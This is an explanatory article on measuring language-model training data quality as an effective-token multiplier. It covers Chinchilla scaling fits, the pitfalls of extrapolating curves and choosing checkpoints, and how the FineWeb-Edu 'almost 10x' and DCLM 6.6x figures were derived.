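# How many unfiltered tokens is a curated token worth? Measuring data quality as an effective-token multiplier

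## What does it mean for one token to be worth several?

A token multiplier measures the quality of a language model's training text. It is the number of tokens from some ordinary dataset that one token of better-chosen text can replace. FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, reportedly matched a rival dataset on one exam with almost ten times fewer tokens, which implies a multiplier of nearly ten. Developers use such figures to choose between datasets, and the figures also affect forecasts of when public text will run out.

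### Pretraining and filtering

A token is the unit of text that a language model processes, usually a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a huge body of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the actual next token. The number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D, describe the size of a pretraining run.

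Much of the text comes from Common Crawl, a public collection of website snapshots that has been growing since 2007. Raw web text is full of menus, gibberish and duplicate pages, and training on these can make a model worse, so developers filter it first. Some filters are rules of thumb. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes rules that drop a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, or if at least two-thirds of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Other filters are meant to assess content. For FineWeb-Edu, the same team had a large language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small model to reproduce those scores. They ran the small model on their whole FineWeb dataset and kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

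A filter selects text from a pool, and its retention rate is the share of the pool's tokens that it keeps. FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion tokens from a pool of 15 trillion, a retention rate of just under 9%. The team had already removed non-English pages, adult sites, many duplicates and a good deal of junk from that pool. In this literature, "unfiltered" data has usually been lightly cleaned, so a multiplier quoted against it usually doesn't measure the gain over raw text.

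To find out whether a filter helps, researchers run an ablation, in which they train models that differ only in their training data and compare the results. They can compare loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. Lower is better, and a loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct token. Every model has to be tested on the same validation text, because some kinds of writing are easier to predict. Researchers can also compare scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional subjects, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

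### The Chinchilla law

Loss falls in a fairly regular way as models and datasets grow. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the results with this formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

The formula is called Chinchilla, after the model that the team built to test its conclusions. E is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because no model can predict text perfectly. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and the calculations below use this term to account for data quality. The exponents α and β set how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow.

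The published constants were slightly off. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), a replication by the research institute Epoch AI, recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. It traced the discrepancy to rounding and to a fitting routine that had stopped too early.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
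|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 |

With the refitted constants, a model of one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.82 + 0.36 + 0.36, or about 2.53. Doubling the tokens reduces only the last term, from 0.36 to 0.28, which lowers the loss to 2.45. More text alone could not bring this model's loss below about 2.17, the limit set by its size.

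Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. The split that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are close. Besiroglu and colleagues put this ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, while the original constants give around 70. The rule of 20 minimizes loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter, because a small model trained on a lot of text is cheap to run.

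The formula remains the most popular of its kind, but it is less reliable outside the range of the runs used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard procedure. They then extended the curves to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the data. For the same target loss, fits that were equally good on the observed runs gave compute estimates that differed by a factor of 14 in the mildest case and 146 in the worst. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the formula's predictions got worse the further they were from the fitted runs. A multiplier read off an extrapolated curve can inherit all of this uncertainty.

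### Defining the multipliers

Suppose that a model reaches some level of performance after training on D_cur tokens of curated text, and that an identical model needs D_ref tokens of a reference dataset to get there. The curated dataset then amounts to D_ref effective tokens, and its token multiplier is

m = D_ref / D_cur.

Similarly, a compute multiplier is the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by training on the reference dataset, divided by the compute needed to reach it by training on the curated one.

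In the Chinchilla law, a multiplier of m replaces D with mD. For the billion-parameter model above, a multiplier of two on 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by 0.08, just as doubling the tokens did. If the same model trains on 2 trillion tokens, the data term is only 0.07, and the same multiplier lowers the loss by less than 0.02. A large multiplier can therefore improve the model very little.

The conversion is also sensitive in the other direction. If a filter halves the data term, the refitted β gives a multiplier of 2^(1/0.366), or 6.7. The original β, which was 0.285 before rounding, gives 11.4. The multiplier is nearly twice as large for the same observed improvement because the two estimates of β differ.

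Even a perfectly measured multiplier is meaningless unless the reader knows what data it was measured against. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study done largely at Apple, tested a filter that selects web pages resembling benchmark questions. On the same ten benchmarks, the filter's compute multiplier was 4.7 relative to the unfiltered pool and 2.1 relative to DCLM-Baseline, a strong filtered dataset from an open research project. The reference data can even be hypothetical. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) defines effective sample size relative to perfectly clean data, so a multiplier on this scale can never exceed one.

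The multiplier depends just as much on how performance is measured. *SmolLM2* (2025), a paper on a small language model, compares a model trained on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu with one trained on 350 billion tokens from DCLM. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on MMLU and two other knowledge-heavy benchmarks, while the DCLM model did better on HellaSwag and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. A FineWeb-Edu token is therefore worth more than one DCLM token on MMLU and less than one on HellaSwag, so no single multiplier describes the whole dataset.

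### Kept tokens, pool tokens and computation

Much of the confusion about multipliers comes from conflating the value of a training token, the value of a token in the pool, and the compute saved. For example, a filter might keep 10 billion tokens from a pool of 100 billion and have a token multiplier of four relative to the pool.

Each token kept by the filter is worth four pool tokens, so the 10 billion kept tokens are worth 40 billion. The full pool held 100 billion, so filtering reduced the total value. The value per pool token is the multiplier times the retention rate, here 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Filtering increases the total only if the multiplier is larger than one divided by the retention rate, which here is ten. A developer with only enough computing power to train on 10 billion tokens is still better off with the filtered text. For a developer with enough to train on the entire pool, filtering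 loses more value than it adds, at least if the model sees each token only once.

In the simplest case, the token multiplier m is the same at every model size and training length. Because C = 6ND, a run on curated text with compute C then reaches the loss of a reference run with compute mC, so the compute multiplier equals the token multiplier, which is four in the example. The compute used for filtering hardly changes this result. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 hours on H100 AI processors to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, compared with an estimated 80,000 hours for the small models in their ablations.

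The two multipliers differ when the developer takes the benefit in another form, such as a smaller model. Suppose the developer replaces the billion-parameter model's 20 billion tokens with 20 billion curated ones that have a multiplier of two. By the refitted law, a model of only about 560 million parameters would then reach the original loss of 2.53. That run needs 1.8 times less computation but saves no tokens. The 1.8x figure is therefore accurate for computation but wrong as a measure of how many unfiltered tokens a curated token is worth.

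### Where the idea came from

Researchers were expressing benefits as extra data before the current interest in filtering. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) measured how much pretraining on English helps a model that will write Python code. It compared models trained on Python from scratch with models pretrained on English and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on Python. It defined the "effective data transferred" as the additional Python a from-scratch model of the same size would have needed to reach the same loss as the fine-tuned model. For a model of 40 million parameters fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, this was about 1,000 times the amount of Python used in fine-tuning.

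From this they derived an "effective data multiplier", the total effective data divided by the fine-tuning data. When fine-tuning data is scarce, it is approximately

k · N^β / D_F^(1−α),

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data and k, α and β are new constants, unrelated to those in the Chinchilla law. For the step from English to Python, α was 0.18, so ten times more Python divides the multiplier by about 6.6. With plenty of Python available, pretraining on English even left the smallest models worse off than training from scratch, a multiplier below one. The setting differs from web filtering in an important way, because the English text was an addition to the Python rather than a selection from it, and the comparison leaves out the cost of reading it. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) later worked out the equivalent quantity from a different formula, found the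 expression unwieldy, and preferred to predict loss directly.

The term "compute multiplier" came from industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used it in an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast for architectural innovations that make training more efficient, "because they're the equivalent of having more compute". That November, Betker (2023) credited the term to Amodei in the blog post *Compute Multipliers* and defined it as a discovery that reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed test loss "across all model scales". He listed new datasets among the things researchers should test in this way. The following month, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced a related measure, the "compute-equivalent gain", for improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use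 a web browser.

Amodei returned to the term in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. In his example, a multiplier of two lets a developer solve 40% of a set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. He wrote that leading companies regularly find multipliers of around 1.2, sometimes of 2, and very occasionally of 10. He conceded that such numbers are "a crude average that ignores a lot of details", since models have different strengths.

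Betker's example has the same factor of two at both budgets, and his definition requires a gain at every scale. The multiplier that Hernandez and colleagues measured instead shrank steadily as the dataset grew. A curated dataset could follow either pattern, and distinguishing between them takes more than a single pair of training runs.

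## How is a multiplier calculated from training runs?

To calculate the multiplier, researchers train one model on the curated text and several on the reference text. The models have the same architecture, parameter count and training procedure, and the reference runs differ only in how many tokens they train on. Plotting loss against tokens for the reference runs gives a falling curve. If the curated run did better, its point lies below the curve, and a horizontal line from that point meets the curve at the number of reference tokens that gives the same loss. The multiplier is this number divided by the number of tokens in the curated run.

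### Reading the horizontal distance

In the earlier example, a billion-parameter model had a loss of 2.53 after 20 billion reference tokens and 2.45 after 40 billion. Suppose the same model reaches 2.49 on the same validation text after 20 billion curated tokens, halfway between the losses of the two reference runs. Researchers normally plot tokens on a logarithmic axis, where the halfway point between 20 and 40 billion is about 28 billion, so the multiplier is 28/20, or 1.4. The experiment measured only the loss difference of 0.04. Converting that difference into tokens requires the slope of the reference curve, and most of the problems with multipliers come from this conversion.

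Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, define the multiplier the same way for optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. They note that at a fixed model size this is also the compute multiplier, since each token requires the same amount of computation in both runs.

Researchers draw the baseline curve in different ways. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) joins neighboring runs with straight lines on a log-log plot. If the target loss is below every loss the baseline reached, it extends the line through the two closest points. Everett and Qiu instead fit a smooth formula to all 76 of their losses, and they mark every multiplier that depends on extending the curve past the longest baseline run.

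In Everett and Qiu's data, the Chinchilla formula missed the measured losses by about 0.014 on average, compared with 0.003 for the formula they chose. Their formula was off by about 0.06 when predicting losses for a model size left out of the fit, but by only 0.006 when predicting the longest run at each size. A multiplier is therefore more reliable when the reference runs include the model size in question.

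The points on the reference curve also have to be comparable. Developers usually lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, as training proceeds. A checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, from the middle of a long run is therefore at a different point in this schedule than the final model from a short run, so their losses aren't directly comparable. The straightforward solution is to do a separate run for every point on the curve, but this takes a lot of compute. In *Mix, Don't Tune*, Jeha, Sedova and colleagues (2026) kept the learning rate constant instead. This let them get a whole curve from one run, but left every model with a somewhat higher loss than it could have had.

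### From loss to accuracy

Training loss can't show which dataset is better, because easier text gives a lower loss whatever its quality. Loss on a shared validation text favors whichever dataset resembles that text. A multiplier based on benchmark accuracy therefore suits most studies of filtering better.

Small models often do no better than chance on multiple-choice benchmarks, so their accuracy stays flat for a long stretch of training and then rises. Researchers handle this with a two-stage fit. The intermediate step measures how much probability the model gives to the text of the correct answers, usually in bits per byte. This is the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions, divided by its length in bytes. It can improve steadily while accuracy is still at chance.

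The first stage fits a formula, often the Chinchilla one with new constants, that predicts this benchmark loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. The second stage fits an S-shaped curve from benchmark loss to accuracy:

accuracy = c + h / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here c is the score of a very weak model, h is the height of the rise, L₀ is the loss at its midpoint and k is its steepness. Combining the two gives a predicted accuracy for any number of parameters and tokens, and so a smooth curve on which to measure the horizontal distance.

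*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used an early version of the two-stage fit to predict average error over a set of benchmarks from loss on general web text. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) replaced the general loss with one specific to each task and made its predictions from a fixed set of small models. The second stage has to be fitted separately for each dataset, because the relation between benchmark loss and accuracy varies with the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found this using two-stage fits on 53 models per dataset.

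That study then averaged the compute ratio over all the accuracy levels that both datasets reached. This average can hide a trend across accuracy levels, and it depends on which dataset's compute is divided by the other's. If the ratio is 2 at one accuracy level and 8 at another, the average is 5. If the datasets are swapped, the ratios are 1/2 and 1/8, and their average corresponds to a multiplier of 3.2. A geometric mean would give a multiplier of 4 either way.

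The second stage may be unreliable beyond the measured runs. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalyzed existing results and found that task performance followed a predictable linear trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared two-stage fits with formulas that predict accuracy directly from compute. The two-stage fits often matched the runs they were fitted to more closely, but predicted the accuracy of larger models less well.

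*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that on the steep middle of the S-curve relating loss to accuracy, a small error in bits per byte becomes a large error in accuracy. Calculating a multiplier requires reading the curve the other way, from accuracy back to loss, and this is more reliable on the steep part. Near the flat ends, a one-percentage-point difference in accuracy can correspond to a large difference in loss, and hence in tokens.

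### Why the token and compute multipliers can be equal

At a fixed model size, the token and compute multipliers are the same by definition. Developers who compare datasets at compute-optimal settings let the model size change too, and it is less obvious that the two should still agree. They do if curation has the effect of multiplying D by a constant m, so that

L_cur(N, D) = L_ref(N, mD).

Write D′ = mD for the effective tokens. A developer with a compute budget C has to choose N and D so that 6ND = C. Since D = D′/m, this is the same as requiring

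6ND′ = mC.

The developer therefore minimizes L_ref(N, D′) subject to 6ND′ = mC, which is the same problem as training on the reference data with a budget of mC. The lowest achievable loss is the same in both cases, so the curated data reduces the compute needed by a factor of m at every budget. This argument works for any loss that depends only on N and D, whether or not it follows the power laws in the Chinchilla formula, but it requires m to be constant. If curation also changes the exponent β, the multiplier varies with the amount of data and the equality fails.

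By the same argument, a developer training on the curated data with budget C should choose the model size that would be best for the reference data with budget mC. With a multiplier of four and the refitted constants, that model is about twice as large as the best model for the reference data at budget C and trains on half as many tokens, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls from around 20 to around 5.

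The evidence on this prediction is mixed. Besiroglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Bi and colleagues in which better data called for fewer tokens per parameter. But *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found a best ratio of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every selection method, even though the compute multipliers differed severalfold. This isn't a clean test, because the study found each dataset's optimum using validation text from that same dataset. Still, it is a reason to doubt that filtering only multiplies D.

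### Small gains on flat curves

Suppose that curated text lowers a model's loss by 0.068, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by about 7%. The model size is the same in both runs, so the terms for N and E cancel, and only the data term B/D^β matters. To match the gain, the reference run needs enough tokens to lower its own data term by 0.068. The multiplier is

m = [ (B/D^β) / (B/D^β − 0.068) ]^(1/β).

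With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, the data term at 100 billion tokens is 0.342. It has to fall by 0.068 to 0.274, a ratio of 1.25, and raising that ratio to the power 1/0.28 gives a multiplier of 2.2. At 1 trillion tokens the data term is only 0.179, so the same reduction of 0.068 takes 5.5 times the tokens. At 10 trillion it takes about 100 times the tokens.

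| Tokens in the curated run | Multiplier, published constants | Multiplier, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 trillion | 5.5 | 81 |
| 10 trillion | 98 | No finite number |

The last column uses the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. By their fit, the whole data term at 10 trillion tokens is about 0.037, so even unlimited reference text could not lower the loss by 0.068. In Everett and Qiu's formula, too, the number of baseline tokens required grows without limit as the target approaches the lowest loss the model size allows, and no amount is enough for a target below that.

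Using the unrounded β of 0.2849 instead of the rounded value raises the multiplier at 10 trillion tokens from 98 to about 580.

This example doesn't show that curated text becomes more valuable as training gets longer, because it holds the loss gain fixed at 0.068, and a real gain would probably shrink. With the published constants, a dataset with a constant multiplier of 2.2 would lower the loss by 0.068 at 100 billion tokens, by 0.036 at 1 trillion and by 0.019 at 10 trillion. To tell a constant multiplier from a growing one, an experiment at 10 trillion tokens would have to distinguish a gain of 0.019 from one of 0.068, and it would need even more precision to estimate the multiplier usefully.

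An error of δ in the loss changes the multiplier by a fraction of roughly δ/(βT), where T is the data term at the target loss. T shrinks as the runs get longer, so the same error changes the multiplier by a larger fraction. If the measured gain of 0.068 could be off by 0.01 in either direction, the multiplier is between 1.9 and 2.5 at 100 billion tokens, between 4.0 and 7.7 at 1 trillion, and between about 31 and 550 at 10 trillion. An error of this size is realistic, since the Chinchilla formula's predictions differed from Everett and Qiu's losses by more than 0.01 on average.

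### A bilingual example

Jeha and colleagues applied the method to Arabic, for which text is scarce. They gave each model 200 million tokens of Arabic web text and asked how much more Arabic would match the benefit of mixing in English. The study took about 1,000 training runs.

For the reference curve, they trained Arabic-only models on seven amounts of text, from 25 million to 2 billion tokens. Each model could make up to 100 passes over its text, or epochs, and they kept the best result along the way. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of the amount of Arabic,

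y = a · ln(D) + b,

and solved it for the D at which an Arabic-only model would match the bilingual one. For the largest model, with 1.43 billion parameters, the fit for validation loss had a = −0.407 and b = 10.94. The bilingual model's loss of 2.692 corresponds to about 630 million tokens of Arabic, and dividing by 200 million gives a multiplier of 3.2.

They repeated this for accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions that they had machine-translated into Arabic. In one comparison, the bilingual and Arabic-only models used the same training settings. In another, they tuned the settings for the bilingual model but left the Arabic-only baseline unchanged.

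| Parameters | Validation loss, same settings | ARC-Easy, same settings | ARC-Easy, bilingual model tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 380 million | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 600 million | 2.6 | 3.1 | 6.4 |
| 1.43 billion | 3.2 | 8.1 | 13.4 |

Jeha and colleagues think accuracy gives higher multipliers than loss because the two measure different things. The validation text comes from the same source as the Arabic training text, so a low loss mainly shows that the model hasn't overfitted to the text it rereads. The science questions require facts that the English text supplies and that 200 million tokens of Arabic mostly lack. This explanation is plausible, but the multipliers based on accuracy are also much more sensitive to small changes in the score. Doubling the amount of Arabic raises the largest model's score by less than two percentage points, so a one-point difference in score changes the multiplier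 by about 45%.

The multiplier depends heavily on the rule for choosing checkpoints. The figure of 13.4 uses each model's checkpoint with the highest ARC-Easy score. A rule that takes less compute is to choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and use its ARC-Easy score. Switching to this rule lowered the tuned bilingual model's score only from 41.4% to 41.1%, but it lowered the score of the Arabic-only model with 2 billion tokens from 41.9% to 38.1% and the whole reference curve by around 2.5 points. As a result, the multiplier rose from 13.4 to 47.4, even though the bilingual model scored slightly lower. No Arabic-only model reached the target under this rule, so the new figure comes from extending the fitted line to 4.7 times the largest amount of Arabic tested.

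Jeha and colleagues treat 47.4 as an upper estimate and 13.4 as an empirical lower bound. Even the lower figure implies 2.7 billion tokens of Arabic, more than any model in the experiment had. They also give two different peak scores for the Arabic-only model with 2 billion tokens, 41.0% in a table and 41.9% in the text, and the bilingual model's 41.4% falls between them. If 41.9% is correct, the Arabic-only model scored higher than the bilingual model with ten times as much Arabic text, so the multiplier was below ten.

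The multipliers based on loss are more reliable, but the straight-line fit affects them too. At 600 million parameters, the Arabic-only model trained on 500 million tokens had a loss of 2.817, lower than the bilingual model's 2.870. The multiplier must therefore be less than 2.5, but the fit gives 2.6. Interpolating between the neighboring runs gives 2.2. For the largest model, interpolation gives 2.7 instead of the fit's 3.2.

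These multipliers also differ from a filter's because they count only unique Arabic tokens and leave out the English ones. The largest bilingual model trained on about 97 billion tokens in total, while its Arabic-only counterpart with 200 million unique tokens trained on at most 20 billion, including repeats. Comparing unique Arabic tokens makes sense for someone who has plenty of computing power and very little Arabic text, but it doesn't measure savings in compute.

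### What a report should state

Readers need enough information to redo the calculation: the reference dataset and how heavily it had already been filtered, the performance measure, the model sizes and token counts, whether any text was repeated, how the curated and reference models were tuned, and the rule for choosing checkpoints. The underlying losses or scores should also be included so that readers who distrust the fitted curve can interpolate between the runs. If the curated model did better than every reference run, the defensible result is a lower bound, such as "more than ten", with any extrapolated figure given separately.

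The report should also include how much results vary between runs that differ only in random seed. *ReScraper* (2026), which compares two methods of cleaning web pages, is a good example. It trained a 400-million-parameter model five times on each dataset. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, and the worst run on the better dataset beat the best run on the other. This is convincing evidence that the first dataset is better. With only one run on each, however, the difference of 0.012 would have had a standard deviation of about 0.005, and any multiplier based on it would have been very rough.

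Repeating large runs five times is too expensive for most teams. *Signal and Noise* (2025) trained ten one-billion-parameter models with different starting values and data orders, and found that the variation in their benchmark scores closely tracked the fluctuation among the last few checkpoints of a single run. A team with one run per dataset can therefore use those checkpoints to estimate the noise.

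Researchers can estimate an error range for the multiplier by bootstrapping. They draw a random sample of their runs with replacement, refit the curves, recalculate the multiplier, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the error range. It usually extends much further above the central estimate than below it, so a single "plus or minus" figure would be misleading. In some samples the reference curve may never reach the target, in which case the range has no upper end.

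Bootstrapping can produce an interval that is far too narrow without anyone noticing. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval only 0.001 wide for the exponent that determines how the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. A more recent reanalysis, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), obtained an interval more than forty times as wide. It could reproduce the narrow interval by starting every refit from the original fit's solution, which is a common shortcut.

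Even a correct bootstrap covers only the uncertainty under one formula and one checkpoint rule. For the bilingual model, changing the checkpoint rule multiplied the result by 3.5, so a report should repeat the calculation under each reasonable choice and give the range of results.

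## What have the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM experiments measured?

The multiplier of nearly ten for FineWeb-Edu comes from one pair of training runs and one benchmark. DCLM's best-known figure, a 6.6-fold saving in computation, comes from comparing two finished models. Neither number measures how much a filter improves on the pool it filters, but the published results are enough to estimate this for both datasets.

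### How FineWeb-Edu's filter defines quality

Penedo and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score the sample pages. A page gets its first point for any basic information relevant to education, even if advertising surrounds it. The third point requires coherent text that introduces concepts from school curricula, and the fifth is for pages perfectly suited to teaching children. The team focused the prompt on primary and middle school material so that the model wouldn't favor highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

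The small classifier that imitates Llama's scores uses an embedding model to convert each page into a list of numbers and a linear formula to turn those numbers into a score. With a cutoff of 3, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% on held-out pages. F1 combines the share of the classifier's picks that Llama would also have kept with the share of Llama's picks that the classifier found. Any multiplier for FineWeb-Edu applies to filtering with this classifier, and a more accurate one might give a different multiplier.

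The results also depend on the cutoff. According to Hugging Face's original web report, *FineWeb*, stricter cutoffs raised scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. A cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, compared with the standard version's 1.3 trillion. Hugging Face found that this larger version did worse than the standard one but still beat unfiltered FineWeb.

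### Where the factor of ten comes from

For the main comparison, Penedo and colleagues trained 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens from each of a dozen datasets. That is about 205 tokens per parameter, ten times the compute-optimal ratio. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model, and 57% on the ARC science questions, compared with 46%.

The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. The next-best dataset on this benchmark was Matrix, which was compiled for the open MAP-Neo language models. The model trained on Matrix took about 300 billion tokens to reach a similar score, which gives a multiplier of 7.9 (300/38). The paper's text instead uses the 350 billion tokens that the Matrix model was trained on in total. That gives 9.2, which the paper rounds to "almost 10x".

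Another version of the claim compares FineWeb-Edu with C4 and Dolma, two older web datasets. The Decoder's *Research shows that high quality education data is key to AI performance*, a news story about the release, reported that either dataset would need up to ten times more data to reach FineWeb-Edu's performance. Their developers had already filtered both. C4's rules drop lines that don't end in punctuation, for example, and Dolma's web text went through quality rules and a toxicity classifier. The factor of ten therefore doesn't measure FineWeb-Edu's advantage over unfiltered text or over FineWeb, the pool from which FineWeb-Edu came.

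The Decoder's wording also reverses the direction of the measurement. The curves show FineWeb-Edu reaching Matrix's final score early. They don't show how long another dataset would take to reach FineWeb-Edu's 37%, because no run went beyond 350 billion tokens. The question makes little sense for C4, which has only 172 billion tokens. A run of 350 billion already goes through it about twice, and one of 3.5 trillion would go through it about 20 times.

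### FineWeb-Edu compared with FineWeb

The FineWeb model finished at 33% on MMLU after 350 billion tokens, and the FineWeb-Edu model had passed that score by 38 billion tokens. The token multiplier over FineWeb on MMLU is therefore at least 350/38, or about nine. This is close to the figure for Matrix because the FineWeb and Matrix models finished with similar scores.

This estimate is rough. The FineWeb-Edu model gained 3.4 percentage points between 38 and 350 billion tokens, or about one point for each doubling of its training text, so a one-point error in either score would change the multiplier by a factor of about two, lowering it to about five or raising it to about 18. Penedo and colleagues averaged two runs per dataset in their shorter experiments, but they gave no error bars.

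The learning rate probably biases the estimate downward. It was still at about 97% of its peak after 38 billion tokens, so a FineWeb-Edu run planned to end there would probably have scored higher than 33.6%.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, FineWeb-Edu scored slightly lower than FineWeb in Hugging Face's 350-billion-token run, so its multiplier on that benchmark is below one. Averaged over all the benchmarks, FineWeb-Edu's advantage was only about two percentage points.

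Loss varies even more with the choice of test text. Penedo and colleagues measured both models' perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, on text from many sources. On ordinary web pages from Common Crawl, perplexity was 14.5 for the FineWeb model and 18.3 for the FineWeb-Edu model. On scientific papers from arXiv, it was 32.3 for the FineWeb model and 23.4 for the FineWeb-Edu model. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb therefore raised the loss on web pages by 0.23 and lowered it on papers by 0.32.

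The refitted Chinchilla constants can roughly convert these differences into tokens. At 350 billion tokens, the data term in the loss formula is about 0.12. A FineWeb model would match the FineWeb-Edu model's loss on web pages after about 19 billion tokens, a multiplier of around 0.05. On the papers, FineWeb-Edu's advantage is larger than the whole data term, so by this formula no amount of FineWeb would match it. These estimates are only orders of magnitude because the constants come from different text. The contrast still makes sense, since the filter removes much of the ordinary writing that makes up the web.

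### DCLM's fixed pool and classifier

DCLM, short for DataComp for Language Models, is a competition in choosing training data. In its filtering track, every participant starts with the same pool of about 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and trains models with the same recipe, so only the selection of text varies. The models range from 412 million to 7 billion parameters, so a team can compare filters on the smallest models with less compute and then check whether the ranking holds on larger ones. The competition scores each model on 53 tasks.

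This design avoids a weakness of the comparison between FineWeb-Edu and Matrix. Those datasets differ in web snapshots, text extraction, deduplication and filtering, and any of these differences could account for part of the factor of nine.

DCLM's organizers built their own dataset, DCLM-Baseline, and found that filtering with a trained classifier was the key step. They used fastText, a fast program that classifies a page by its words and short word sequences, and trained it to distinguish positive examples from random web pages. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The organizers kept the highest-scoring 10% of pages. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found, with a different filter,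 that the best share to keep grows with the compute budget.

DCLM's filter selects text that resembles a helpful answer, while FineWeb-Edu's selects text that resembles a lesson. This may partly explain why, in the *SmolLM2* comparison, the model trained on DCLM did better on HellaSwag and everyday reasoning while the one trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on MMLU.

DCLM ranks datasets by benchmark score at each model size, so its results aren't multipliers. A multiplier can be estimated indirectly from the Apple study of benchmark-matched filtering, which found compute multipliers of 4.7 over the unfiltered pool and 2.1 over DCLM-Baseline. Dividing 4.7 by 2.1 gives DCLM-Baseline a compute multiplier of about 2.2 over its pool. This result is approximate because each figure is an average of ratios over a different range of accuracy. It is still probably the best available figure for what DCLM's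 filter adds, and it is a third of the better-known 6.6.

### The comparison with Llama 3

The figure of 6.6 compares the training compute of two models. DCLM's organizers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. DCLM's model scored 64% on MMLU and Meta's scored 66%, and their averages over the 53 tasks were similar. By the formula C = 6ND, training took about 1.1 × 10²³ operations for DCLM's model and about 7.2 × 10²³ for Meta's, which confirms the ratio of 6.6. Meta's model trained on 5.8 times as many tokens, and the compute ratio is higher because it also has more parameters.

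The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is much weaker evidence about data than an ablation. The two models differ in architecture, training schedule and tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens), so a token isn't the same amount of text in both. Any of these differences could have saved or wasted computation.

The reference dataset is also unknown, because Meta hasn't released Llama 3's training text. Meta has described filtering it, and Hugging Face quotes the company as saying it used Llama 2 to help build text-quality classifiers for Llama 3. The ratio therefore compares one filtered dataset with another, and could be lower or higher against unfiltered text.

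Llama 3 8B is also on a very flat part of the loss curve, at almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. If the two datasets were equal in quality, the refitted Chinchilla law predicts that Llama 3 8B's loss would be only about 0.04 lower, despite using 6.6 times as much compute. A modest improvement in the other model from any source, such as a better training schedule, could cancel that difference and look like a multiplier of 6.6.

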